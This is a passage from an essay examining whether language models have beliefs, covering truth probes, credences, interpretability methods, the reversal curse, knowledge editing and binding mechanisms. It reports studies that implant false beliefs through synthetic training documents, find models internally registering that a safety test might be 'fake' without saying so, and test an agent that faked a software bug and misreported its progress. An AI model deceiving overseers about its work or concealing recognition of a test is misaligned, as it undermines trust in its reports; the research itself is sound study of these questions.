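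We would expect this if early layers register which words go together and later ones take account of "not". It also means that the older failures don't show that models lack a general marker of truth, since a researcher who probes the wrong layer can miss one. But a probe that works on sentences with "not" could still be tracking what most people accept rather than what is true. To separate the two, researchers would need statements that most people get wrong and that the model has good evidence about.

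### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether an internal state represents what a model believes.

- **Accuracy.** The state should track truth. If a probe reports that a model takes Rome to be in Peru and Vienna in Chad, it has probably found something other than belief.
- **Coherence.** The state should be logically consistent across statements, for instance by not marking both a statement and its negation as true.
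- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the state should work on different subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works on animals.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the state when it produces its output.

Because beliefs can be false, accuracy makes sense as a requirement on most of a model's states taken together rather than on each one. It then resembles Davidson's principle of charity, since we could not identify false beliefs without a large number of true ones to start from.

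Uniformity is the most useful criterion in practice and also the easiest to dispute. If a probe works the same way everywhere, researchers can use it to find out what a model believes about subjects where they don't know the truth themselves. But a network might store information about cities and animals in different forms and still have beliefs about both. Herrmann and Levinstein say that uniformity comes in degrees and expect real models to be partly uniform. They also acknowledge that on many accounts of belief, a believer needs no internal representations.

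Othello-GPT does well on accuracy and use. Its coherence is in doubt because its local rules conflict, and it can't show uniformity across subjects because it handles only Othello. Truth probes are designed for uniformity from the start, but researchers still have to show that the network uses what the probes find. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that current methods don't meet all four criteria.

### Degrees of belief

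Ana may be fairly sure that it will rain without being certain. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and measure it from 0 to 1. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street doubt that we can reliably measure a language model's credences. Millière and Buckner summarise their objections to three methods of measuring them.

The most direct way to measure a model's credence is to ask for it. A model may reply that it is 80 per cent confident that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but software chooses each token partly at random, so the next run may produce a different figure. Another method is to put the question many times and count the answers. The result then depends on settings that the user controls, such as temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more or less random. If a network gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.2, it will answer "Canberra" 80 per cent of the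 time at a temperature of 1, about 94 per cent at 0.5 and about 67 per cent at 2. The network is the same each time, so these frequencies can't all be its credence.

Even if a researcher ignores the settings and reads the 0.8 directly, it is the probability of a token, whereas a credence concerns a proposition. The model could express the same proposition by starting its answer with "Canberra", "The" or "It's", so the probability is split among them. A high probability may also have nothing to do with belief. After "To be or not to", the word "be" is very likely, but the model need not be confident of anything except the wording of the line.

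These objections show that each measure is unreliable by itself, but they don't show that models have no credences. People's reports of their own confidence are unreliable too. Ramsey's method, which measures belief from choices among bets, would avoid some of these problems. If a model's choices between bets on Canberra and bets on a coin or a die stayed the same however researchers worded the bets, those choices would be better evidence of its credences than the percentages it reports.

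### Chalmers's proposal to log a system's attitudes

Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that the concepts of killing and of humans would both be active in a system that represented "Kill humans" and in one that represented "Don't kill humans", so identifying the active concepts doesn't tell us which of the two a system represents. Finding a state that can be true doesn't tell us whether it is a belief either, because a system that represents a coming war may be predicting it, supposing it for the sake of argument or aiming at it.

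Chalmers therefore proposes what he calls *thought logging*, a program that would list an AI system's attitudes as they change. Part of a log for a chess program might look like this:

- Goal: to win the game.
- Judgement, with credence 0.8: moving the queen to f8 will win.
- Goal: to move the queen to f8.

He compares the project to one that David Lewis described in 1974, which was to work out the beliefs, desires and meanings of a man called Karl from all the physical facts about him. Davidson's interpreter has only Karl's behaviour as evidence. Nobody has all the physical facts about a human brain, but developers have nearly complete information about the computations in their own models.

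A complete log may be impossible, because a system that believes it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or Tuesday, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests recording only active judgements or the most important attitudes. Externalism raises another difficulty, because internally identical networks on Earth and Twin Earth would need different entries for "water". Chalmers suggests giving the logging program facts about the system's surroundings. He also suggests writing entries such as "the clear liquid around here", which would be correct on both planets.

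The log would record generalised attitudes, which don't require a mind, to avoid arguing about whether machines have minds. On Chalmers's view, even a thermostat plausibly has these attitudes, because it represents the current temperature and aims for another. The log is therefore possible in principle for almost any system, but an entry in it is no evidence that the system believes or wants anything in the ordinary sense.

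Chalmers assesses four existing methods, none of which yet does what he wants. In *causal tracing*, researchers disrupt a network's activity and find which parts they must restore for it to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" again. They can then edit those parts so that the network completes the sentence with "Rome" and produces advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But the edited network doesn't name the Eiffel Tower when it has to complete a sentence that starts with Rome and should end with a tower, so the edit has not produced a robust belief. The method also deals with only one fact at a time.

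*Probes* combined with interventions give better evidence of content, as they did for Othello-GPT. To train a probe, however, researchers must already know which propositions are true, which is much easier for a board game than for the world at large. It is also unclear how to train a probe for goals without independent information about the system's goals.

With *sparse auto-encoders*, researchers don't have to choose propositions in advance. These are small additional networks that learn to re-express a model's activity as a few active features from a very large set. In 2024 researchers applied one with 34 million features to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. One feature responded to both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. But "Golden Gate Bridge" is a concept, which can't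 be true or false. A log has to contain propositions, such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is large", and researchers are only beginning to find out how networks join concepts into propositions.

Some models write out steps before they answer. These steps are already in sentences and may mention goals and probabilities, but they are often a false account of why the model answered as it did, and they probably leave out a great deal.

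Better methods might fix most of these faults, but a log in English may still be unable to record some contents. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that if models' states have content, training may have given them contents that match no human concept. Chalmers allows for this by admitting propositions that our language can't express and that would need a new notation. The frog raises a simpler version of the problem, since "There is a fly" would be a misleading entry for a state whose function is to detect anything small, dark and moving.

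## Whether a model's attitudes form a coherent whole

Chalmers proposes a log that would list a model's attitudes one at a time. A holist would want to know whether those attitudes depend on one another. According to moderate holism, a believer will accept the plain consequences of its beliefs, adjust other beliefs when one changes, and give the same answer when someone rewords a question. For example, if Ana believes that her flight leaves from Milan, she should name Milan whether someone asks where she is flying from or where her plane takes off.

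### Learning a fact in one direction only

If Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, then the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models of the time often failed to take this step. They made up people and achievements so that no model could have read about them before, then trained GPT-3 further on 30 phrasings of each fact. Some facts always put the description before the name, and others always put the name first. The largest GPT-3 then answered new questions with these success rates:

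| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50 per cent is partly due to strict marking, since a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. Strict marking doesn't explain the 0 per cent, because in that test the model had only to supply a name, and it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one. More training data didn't help, and neither did adding other facts that appeared in both orders.

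Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named 79 per cent of the parents, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When asked to name the child of each parent it had identified, it succeeded only 33 per cent of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. This is weaker evidence of incoherence, because the second question is harder for anyone. Many people who once read the name of Cruise's mother would not remember whose mother she was if they saw her name by itself.

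Models can easily reverse a fact that appears in the prompt, so they can draw the inference. The problem is what training stores. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training a network to predict B after A changes how the network processes A but need not change how it processes B.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, but that models do far better if developers also train them on text in reverse order, with names kept intact. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) finds in controlled experiments that accuracy is almost equal in both directions once training includes both orders. It attributes the failure to learning from left to right, not to difficulty with the idea of an inverse relation. Some tests were also unfair. *A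 Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always give something that follows from it; for example, "Hawthorne is a composer" doesn't imply that the composer is Hawthorne.

According to *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), however, even models that have learned to answer in both directions seem to store the two directions as separate entries. A person who believes that Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* has one belief, which she can express in either order. Two entries that always agreed would satisfy Davidson's interpreter, but they would stop agreeing if someone changed only one.

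### Changing one fact

Researchers can make changes of this kind by editing a network, as they did to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a test of about 5,000 edits to find out what else changes. One edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. If the model now believes this, it should also do the following:

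- name Prince as a sibling of Carminowe
- include Carminowe's profession among those of Prince's siblings
- count Carminowe as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince
- give the same answer about "Prince Roger Nelson", Prince's full name
- still name Tyka Nelson as Prince's sister
- still name the same woman as Prince's mother.

Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on five language models. The methods were good at changing the chosen fact but often failed to update related facts. Larger models did better. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the network, worked best.

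Editing can also change too much. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues measured both kinds of error for five editing methods on GPT-J, an old and fairly small model. On average, the edits changed 62.53 per cent of the facts that should have changed, but also disturbed 64.74 per cent of those that should have stayed the same. They propose a method that does better on both counts, by at least 7 per cent.

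We learn more from these failures about the editing tools than about whether models have beliefs. If a surgeon could rewrite one of Ana's memories by altering a few of her neurons, we wouldn't expect her other memories to change to match immediately, but we would expect her to notice the mismatch when someone asked about it. An edited network has no opportunity to detect a mismatch unless the conflicting facts come up together. Before the edit, its answers about Prince's family probably agreed because the training text agreed, not because the network compared them. Stating the fact in the prompt works, which again suggests that models can work out a fact's consequences when the prompt includes it.

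It isn't always clear which other beliefs ought to change either. If Lionel Messi joins a club in another country, he will probably move house, but he might commute. A believer needs a good deal of background knowledge to decide what to revise, as a holist would expect.

### Implanting a fact by training

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make models believe falsehoods more thoroughly. They implanted 24 false claims, mostly in the language model Llama 3.3 70B, and compared three methods: stating the claim in a persuasive prompt, editing the network, and training it on tens of thousands of documents written as if the claim were true. Another language model wrote these documents, which included news articles, academic papers and textbook chapters.

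One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To find out how widely the claim affected the model's other answers, Slocum and colleagues asked it for a program to run a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The estimate depends on baking temperature only indirectly, because hotter ovens wear out sooner. They also challenged the claim by warning the model that someone had trained it on something false, or by having a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

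Editing did badly almost everywhere. Persuasive prompts affected the model's work on related tasks, but the model often gave up the claim under pressure. Training on documents did best. The trained models usually used the false claim and then defended it, except when the claim was among the most implausible. Asking one of these models to think for longer made no consistent difference.

This is the best evidence so far that a fact a model learns in training can connect with its other knowledge in the way holism requires. The documents described an imaginary background for each claim, including some of its implications, so a model could have learned those directly. But code for an oven looks very little like a news article about cakes, so that result is harder to explain this way. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the true version or the false one, and Slocum and colleagues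 left out unclear answers, so their rates don't show how often a model was undecided.

The results were worse for claims that contradict basic science. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse-cube law used this law to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong, it could correctly identify the law as false. (Gravity weakens with the square of the distance.) This model does poorly on the first two predictions of holism, because it doesn't treat critics of the law it calculates with as mistaken.

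Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single small model to accept any fact that appears between certain markers in its prompt. They counted a success only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions about facts that had not appeared in training, the success rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The starting rate was low largely because the original model nearly always mentioned the prompt when it went along with a fact. When a user challenged the new beliefs, they held up less well than those produced by Slocum and colleagues' method.

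Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean "behaves as if it believes". They also rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, which raised some scores but, as they admit, made those scores harder to trust. A holist should worry about this too, because consistent answers are good evidence of belief when nobody has trained the system to pass that test, but if developers reward a model for appearing consistent, its consistency may show only that the training worked.

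### Rewording questions and comparing choices

A believer's answer should depend on what a question asks, not on its phrasing. Millière and Buckner describe evidence that small changes in phrasing can make a model's performance collapse. Models can also fail in the opposite way, by giving the same answer when a small change in wording changes the question. Some models that solve advanced mathematical problems have failed on variations of the puzzle about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. If the puzzle is changed to include two kilograms of feathers, a model that still answers that they weigh the same is responding to the familiar wording rather than to what the question asks.

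A fair test has to rule out two simpler explanations for why a chatbot's answers change when a question is reworded. The first is chance. The software chooses tokens partly at random, so even the same wording can produce different answers. If a chatbot answers "Berdychiv" eight times out of ten to one wording and seven times to another, the wording may have made no difference. A drop to one time in ten would be hard to explain by chance. The second is that some rewordings add information. "Balzac married in Paris, didn't he?" shows that the user thinks he did, and a person who was unsure might reasonably give that some weight.

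Researchers can test whether a model's desires are coherent by offering it many choices between two outcomes and checking whether its preferences are ever circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. They also need to present each pair in both orders, because a model that always picks the first option will choose A over B in one order and B over A when the order is reversed.

Consistent choices would still not be enough to show that a system desires what it chooses. A program that always picked the option that came first in the alphabet would have a complete ranking with no cycles, whatever order the options were presented in, but it would rank an earthquake above a pear only because of the spelling. For us to credit a system with desires, its choices should depend on its other attitudes. For example, if it chooses a new dam over a new road and then learns that the dam would flood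 a village, its choice should at least be open to change. An agent with tools should also tend to bring about the outcomes it has chosen when it gets the chance.

### When a model ought to be coherent

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a language model may be arational or irrational, depending on how its developers trained it. They call a toaster arational because standards of rationality don't apply to it, and they reserve "irrational" for something that is subject to those standards but fails to meet them, such as a person who believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't.

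Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that a belief is defective if it is false. This standard doesn't apply to all states that represent the world. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant hasn't made a mistake if she works in a bank. The standard also doesn't apply to a network trained only to predict text, because its task is to match that text even where the text is false or contradicts itself. They conclude that such a network has no beliefs and is under no obligation to be coherent.

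Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, Hofweber and colleagues think that rewarding a model for truthfulness can make truth part of what its internal states are for. Such a model ought to be coherent, because contradictory states cannot all be true. Hofweber and colleagues also think that connecting a model to the world through a camera, or choosing its training text for truthfulness, might have the same effect.

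They extend the argument to degrees of belief. To measure a model's credence in p, they ask "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of every way of agreeing, written as(p), and every way of disagreeing, written ds(p). Then:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

This removes one difficulty with reading credences from token probabilities, since "yes" and "indeed" now count towards the same total. Suppose we ask a model whether Balzac married in Berdychiv, and it gives a probability of 0.6 to agreeing, 0.2 to disagreeing and the rest to evasive replies. Its credence that he did is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. When we ask whether he did *not* marry there, it gives 0.3 to agreeing and 0.3 to disagreeing, so its credence in the negation is 0.5. The two credences should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.25.

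Coherence matters partly because a coherent pair of credences can be more accurate than an incoherent pair whatever the facts are. We can measure inaccuracy by squaring each credence's distance from the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0, and adding the results. For comparison, take a model with credences of 0.625 and 0.375.

| | Inaccuracy of 0.75 and 0.5 | Inaccuracy of 0.625 and 0.375 |
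|---|---|---|
| If he married in Berdychiv | 0.3125 | 0.28125 |
| If he didn't | 0.8125 | 0.78125 |

The second model does better in both cases. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that does better in every case. A system that aims at the truth therefore has a reason to be coherent, and Hofweber and colleagues think this applies to models as it does to people. They add that their measure works only for models that answer sincerely.

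If they are right, contradictions in current models are hard to interpret. A chatbot that contradicts itself may be failing to aim at the truth, or it may be succeeding at its earlier task of reproducing text by people who disagreed. To tell these explanations apart, Hofweber and colleagues propose training new models on text whose coherence researchers control. They report that in related experiments a model's probabilities reflected how incoherent its training text was, but its beliefs changed very differently from how an ideal reasoner's would.

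Hofweber and colleagues first ask whether a state is a belief, and then whether it ought to agree with the model's other beliefs. For Davidson, the answer to the first question already depends on coherence. On his view, we can't excuse a badly incoherent model's beliefs by citing its training text, because a model without enough coherence has no beliefs.

### Network, conversation or character

The model that used the inverse-cube law in some tests and rejected it in another seems to contradict itself, but whether it does depends on what we count as the believer. Its network could be running two conversations at once. In one, a student asks how gravity weakens with distance, and the model gives the inverse-cube law. In the other, an editor asks it to check an essay, and it marks the same law as an error.

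If the believer is the trained network, it accepts and rejects the same proposition at the same time. If each conversation has its own believer, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggested, two believers disagree and neither is incoherent. Both exchanges could also happen in one conversation, if the user first asks the chatbot to play a physicist from a universe with different laws and later asks it to drop the role. The conversation as a whole then contains a contradiction. But if the attitudes belong to the characters the chatbot plays, the physicist has one consistent view and the editor's assistant has another.

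We could make almost any system look coherent by dividing it finely enough, so we need a reason for where we draw the lines. One reason to treat a conversation as a unit is that what came earlier in it affects every later reply, while two conversations usually have no effect on each other. But we could also treat the network as the unit, because it stores what all the conversations draw on. If developers retrain it to say that Balzac married in Paris, the answer will change in every conversation.

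The case for attributing beliefs to the characters a model plays is weaker. A novelist can give two characters opposite opinions without holding either, and we learn what she believes from what she writes and does outside the novel. A character is a plausible believer only if it keeps its views across changes of topic and can't be removed by a single request from the user.

Some attitudes may therefore belong to the network and others to a single conversation. If a model believes anything about where Balzac married, the network is the natural candidate for the believer, since it held the information before anyone asked. If Ana tells a chatbot that her flight leaves from Milan, only that conversation contains the information. The reversal curse is a failure of the network, and it largely disappears within a conversation that states the fact. So a study that asks each question in a fresh conversation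 tests the network's coherence, while a debate over several turns also tests whether the conversation is coherent.

### How much incoherence a believer can have

When critics point to mistakes by language models, defenders often reply that people make similar ones. The comparison is fair only if people and models face similar conditions. Psychologists have often found that people have more trouble recalling things in reverse, as when they recite the alphabet backwards, though Berglund and colleagues know of no case in which people who had learned a fact in one direction were completely unable to use it in the other. But a model that has just been trained on a fact through a few dozen short sentences, with no chance to think about it, is in a worse position than a person who learns it from a friend.

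People also fail to put their beliefs together. Ana knows that the library is shut on Mondays and that today is Monday, yet she walks there anyway. We don't conclude that she lacked one of these beliefs. When she reaches the locked door, she realises her mistake without anyone telling her anything new, and she can explain what she did wrong. A model that corrects itself when both facts come up together has done something similar.

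Davidson's holism allows for mistakes like Ana's, as long as they are exceptions. How much incoherence moderate holism can tolerate therefore depends on how obvious the missed consequence is and how often the believer misses it. A model that doesn't connect baking temperatures with the cost of maintaining ovens has missed a consequence that many bakers would miss. The GPT-3 model that learned about Uriah Hawthorne nearly always missed the most obvious consequence. It had learned to complete some sentences about him, but there is little reason to say it believed he was a composer.

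The model that had learned to bake cakes at 450°F is a much better candidate for belief, because it used the temperature in code and advice and defended it in argument. The one that had learned the inverse-cube law falls between the two, and there may be no definite answer about what, if anything, it believed about gravity. Under strong holism, that uncertainty would spread to everything else in the network. On the moderate view, a network could be thoroughly confused about gravity and still have a definite, though false, belief about cakes.

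## Whether a model's thoughts are built like sentences

A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should also be able to consider whether bread does. Sentences work the same way, since anyone who understands "Cakes bake at 450°F" and knows the word "bread" can understand "Bread bakes at 450°F". The language of thought that Fodor proposed in 1975 would explain this similarity, because its symbols combine by rules of grammar, as words do. It isn't English or any other spoken language, and Fodor believed that creatures who never speak could also have a language of thought.

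Davidson says only that the *contents* of thoughts parallel the meanings of sentences. Fodor adds that the vehicles of thoughts, the physical states that carry those contents, have parts that work like words.

### Productivity, systematicity and the generality constraint

Language is productive, meaning that speakers can use a finite stock of words and rules to produce and understand endlessly many new sentences. It is also systematic, so that anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry", to use Millière and Buckner's example. The usual explanation of both features is compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and their arrangement.

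Fodor explains thought in the same way. When Ana thinks that Jerry loves Paul, she has inner symbols for Jerry, loving and Paul arranged in a certain way, and she can rearrange them to think that Paul loves Jerry. Inner symbols would also explain how a physical process can follow logic. If the symbol for "it is wet" is part of the symbol for "it is wet and windy", a mechanism can get from the second thought to the first by copying that part.

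The argument from systematicity is stronger than the one from productivity. Nobody has infinitely many thoughts, so we have to ignore limits of memory and lifespan to call thought productive. Even with those limits, it would be very strange to meet someone who could think that Jerry loves Paul but couldn't think that Paul loves Jerry.

In 1982 Gareth Evans proposed a related condition, the generality constraint. Someone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G for every property G she has a concept of, and that *b* is F for every *b* she can think about. Evans made an exception for combinations that make no sense, such as a number being wilted. Fodor treats systematicity as a fact about minds that a theory has to explain, whereas Evans treats generality as part of what it takes to have such thoughts. On Evans's view, a machine that fell far short of generality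 wouldn't have them. He preferred to say that a thinker exercises several abilities together, such as Ana's ability to think about her neighbour and her grasp of what it is to be kind, and he did not infer that thoughts consist of inner symbols.

### The dilemma for neural networks

In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used systematicity to argue against neural networks as a theory of the mind. A classical program, in their sense, stores separate symbols and applies rules to them according to how they are arranged. A neural network has patterns of activity spread over many units. They argued that a network that isn't systematic fails as a model of thought, and that one that is systematic merely implements a classical system.

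We can see the difficulty by supposing that a network has one list of numbers for Jerry, one for loving and one for Paul, and represents a thought by adding them up:

Jerry + loves + Paul = Paul + loves + Jerry

The two totals are the same, so they don't show who loves whom. The network needs some way of binding each person to a role.

If networks turned out to implement classical systems, researchers who hoped to replace the classical theory would be disappointed, but this would not count against machine thought. A network that implemented a language of thought would have the structure that Fodor thinks a thinker needs. Only a failure of systematicity would be a reason for doubt, and researchers can test for that.

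One way to test whether a model's thoughts are built like sentences is to train a network on an artificial language while holding back certain combinations. Millière and Buckner report that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, did almost perfectly when they had to put a familiar word into a familiar construction, but failed almost completely when the construction was new, for example when phrases nested more deeply than in training. Later researchers traced some of these failures to accidental features of the test's notation, and the networks improved significantly once those features were removed.

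In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of small invented languages, so that it had to learn how to infer a new language's rules from a few examples. For instance, if "dax" means a red dot, "wif" a green dot and "dax fep" three red dots, then "wif fep" should mean three green dots. On new tasks the network was as accurate as people and made similar mistakes. Critics replied that the network fails on trivial variations, that its success depends on which labels go with which meanings, and that it can't handle more repetitions than appeared in its training.

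The dependence on labels seems the most damaging of these. People also lose track of long or deeply nested sentences, so a limit on repetitions could come from limited memory. But someone who had grasped the rule for "fep" wouldn't lose it because "dax" now meant green. Millière and Buckner think the dispute depends partly on whether we compare networks with an ideal symbol system or with real people, who are not perfectly systematic. For questions about belief, we should compare networks with people, since we already credit people with beliefs.

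### How a model keeps two people apart

Researchers have also looked inside networks for the binding mechanism. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models pairs of sentences such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand". To say which city Bob lives in, a model has to know that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand and keep track of which person was paired with which country.

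Feng and Steinhardt found that the network adds a *binding vector*, a further list of numbers, to its activity for each name and each country. If we write e₁ and e₂ for the names' binding vectors and a₁ and a₂ for the countries', the network has:

- Alice + e₁ and France + a₁
- Bob + e₂ and Thailand + a₂.

When the question is about Bob, the network looks for the country whose binding vector goes with e₂. It finds Thailand and answers "Bangkok".

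To test this account, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference a₂ − a₁ from 500 samples. They then added it to the activity for the first country and subtracted it from the activity for the second:

France + a₁ + (a₂ − a₁) = France + a₂

Thailand + a₂ − (a₂ − a₁) = Thailand + a₁

If the account is right, the model should now say that Bob lives in Paris. These were the results for LLaMA-30b, a model made by Meta, counting an answer as correct if it fits the original sentences:

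| Intervention | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' vectors | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the names' vectors | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Use random vectors on the countries | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Accuracy near zero means the model reliably paired each person with the other's country. If the swap had only disrupted the model's answers, about half of them would have been right. Swapping both sets of vectors restores the original pairs, as the account predicts.

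Binding vectors from a task about coloured shapes also worked on the capitals task, though less well. In a version with three pairs, they gave an accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.88 for the capitals task's own vectors and a third for guessing. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in all the sufficiently large models they studied, but they found a different one in one question-answering task. They speak of what a model "believes" only for convenience and don't claim that it has beliefs as people do.

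This is good evidence that the network has reusable parts and a way of joining them, which is much of what Fodor required. But a binding vector marks only that Alice and France go together, not how they are related. That is enough here because only Alice could be the resident. In "Jerry loves Paul", either person could fill either role. The mechanism might distinguish the roles, since it uses different vectors for the two members of a pair, but the capitals task doesn't test this. The addition also works only because the network keeps separate activity for each word. If it added all four lists together, the total would be the same whichever country Bob lived in.

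With longer lists, models use more than one mechanism to retrieve an answer. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with up to 72 billion parameters, using lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". Asked who loves pie, a model can locate "pie" in the second entry and return the name from that entry. In a test with twenty entries, this method worked well near the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle it explained only about 20 per cent of one model's behaviour and tended to pick neighbouring entries. The models compensated with two other mechanisms. One finds the partner of the word in the question, and the other points directly to the answer.

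Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three in a formula that matched the model's output probabilities with a score of 0.95 out of 1. A formula using only position in the list scored 0.44, worse than assuming that every entry was equally likely. These models are only approximately systematic, whereas a classical program with a table of names and foods would look up the tenth entry as reliably as the first.

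### Learning to look up a variable

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer from scratch and watched a binding mechanism develop. The training data were 17-line programs with lines such as "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j", and the network had to give the value of one variable at the end of each program. To find that w is 2, it must follow the chain from w to j to k and ignore other lines.

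At first the model learned only to answer with a number, and was right about 12 per cent of the time. It then learned to favour numbers from the first two lines of a program, which raised its accuracy to 56 per cent. Its accuracy eventually exceeded 99.9 per cent on programs it had not seen in training.

Wu and colleagues studied the final mechanism by running the network on a second program that differed only in the starting number, then transplanting activity from that run into the original run. If the network switched to the new number, the transplanted activity must have carried it. For most programs, this showed the number moving along the chain of variables one step at a time in successive layers. The network had learned to use its activity as a memory where it could look up a value by its variable's name. But it kept its early shortcut of usually taking the number straight from the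 first line when the answer was there.

Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that this network implements a classical system. That seems right for the general mechanism but not for the shortcut, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the network tracks only what the task requires, not the state of the whole program. It is also a toy network trained on one task, so it shows what transformers can learn but doesn't establish what a chatbot does in the Jerry and Paul example.

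Another limit of the binding studies is that the models' input is text, which already consists of separate words in a particular order. Some of the structure inside the network may come from that input, so the studies provide less evidence about thoughts that don't appear in the prompt.

### Thoughts that a model could put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for thoughts of this kind, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they worked out which change in internal activity would, on average across a thousand texts, make the model more likely to produce that token immediately or later. They could then list the words that the activity at any point most favoured.

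When the model reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider", a word that is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the part of the activity that favours "spider" with one that favours "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, replacements like this produced the new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

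Another experiment bears on Evans's constraint. The researchers replaced the model's representation of France with its representation of China in sentences about a country's capital, language and continent, and the model completed each one as if it were about China. One representation could therefore combine with many predicates. But in 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. The failures don't show that the model's thoughts about numbers lack generality, because the method can find only concepts that a single token names, and the model may represent small numbers in some other way.

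A model can also use information without this kind of representation. When researchers replaced Sonnet 4.5's representation of "Spanish" with "French" as it read a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in Spanish when it had to.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only a bag of concepts, which Chalmers thinks is not enough to identify a proposition. A list with "Jerry", "loves" and "Paul" would not show who loves whom. The ant experiment goes a little further, because it shows that the concept has the role of the animal whose legs the model has to count. But it doesn't show whether a state with the structure of a sentence gives the concept that role.

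### Are the written steps the model's thoughts?

The steps that many models write before they answer are sentences. They can help produce the answer, as figures on paper help a person do long division. Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence of this. When they suppressed the strongest verbalizable representations, Sonnet 4.5 did much better on maths problems if it wrote out its steps than if it had to answer at once. They think writing lets the model put on the page what it would otherwise have to hold internally.

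As Chalmers warned, though, the written steps may not describe the rest of what the network does. When Opus 4.5 answered "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" without writing any steps, 21, 42 and 49 rose to the top of its internal word lists in that order. Written steps with the same numbers would have described that calculation accurately. But in some safety tests, words such as "fake" appeared in the internal lists when the output didn't mention that the situation might be a test.

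A researcher can test whether a model relies on a written step by altering it. Suppose a model writes that 4 + 17 is 21, and she changes the 21 to 22 before it continues. If the final answer changes from 49 to 51, the model relied on the written number. If the answer is still 49, the model may have worked it out separately or corrected the mistake along the way, so she also needs to check for a correction. A step the model relies on is part of its reasoning. A step that doesn't affect the answer may still be a correct report, or it may just be the kind of sentence that usually appears in a worked solution.

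A step can be part of the reasoning without expressing a belief, because people and models both write down suppositions and then reject them. An inaccurate account of its reasons also doesn't show that a model has no beliefs. A manager who hires his cousin may be wrong when he says he chose her for her qualifications, but still believe that she is qualified.

What a model is ready to write can also affect what it does silently, even though its written reasoning may be a poor record of how it reached a particular answer. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on its principles when interrupted during a task and asked for them. They then tested it on cases in which an agent had faked a software bug and had to report on its progress, without asking for any reflection. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they suppressed the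 ethical concepts that training had added to its internal states, the score rose to 0.22.

### Content without inner sentences

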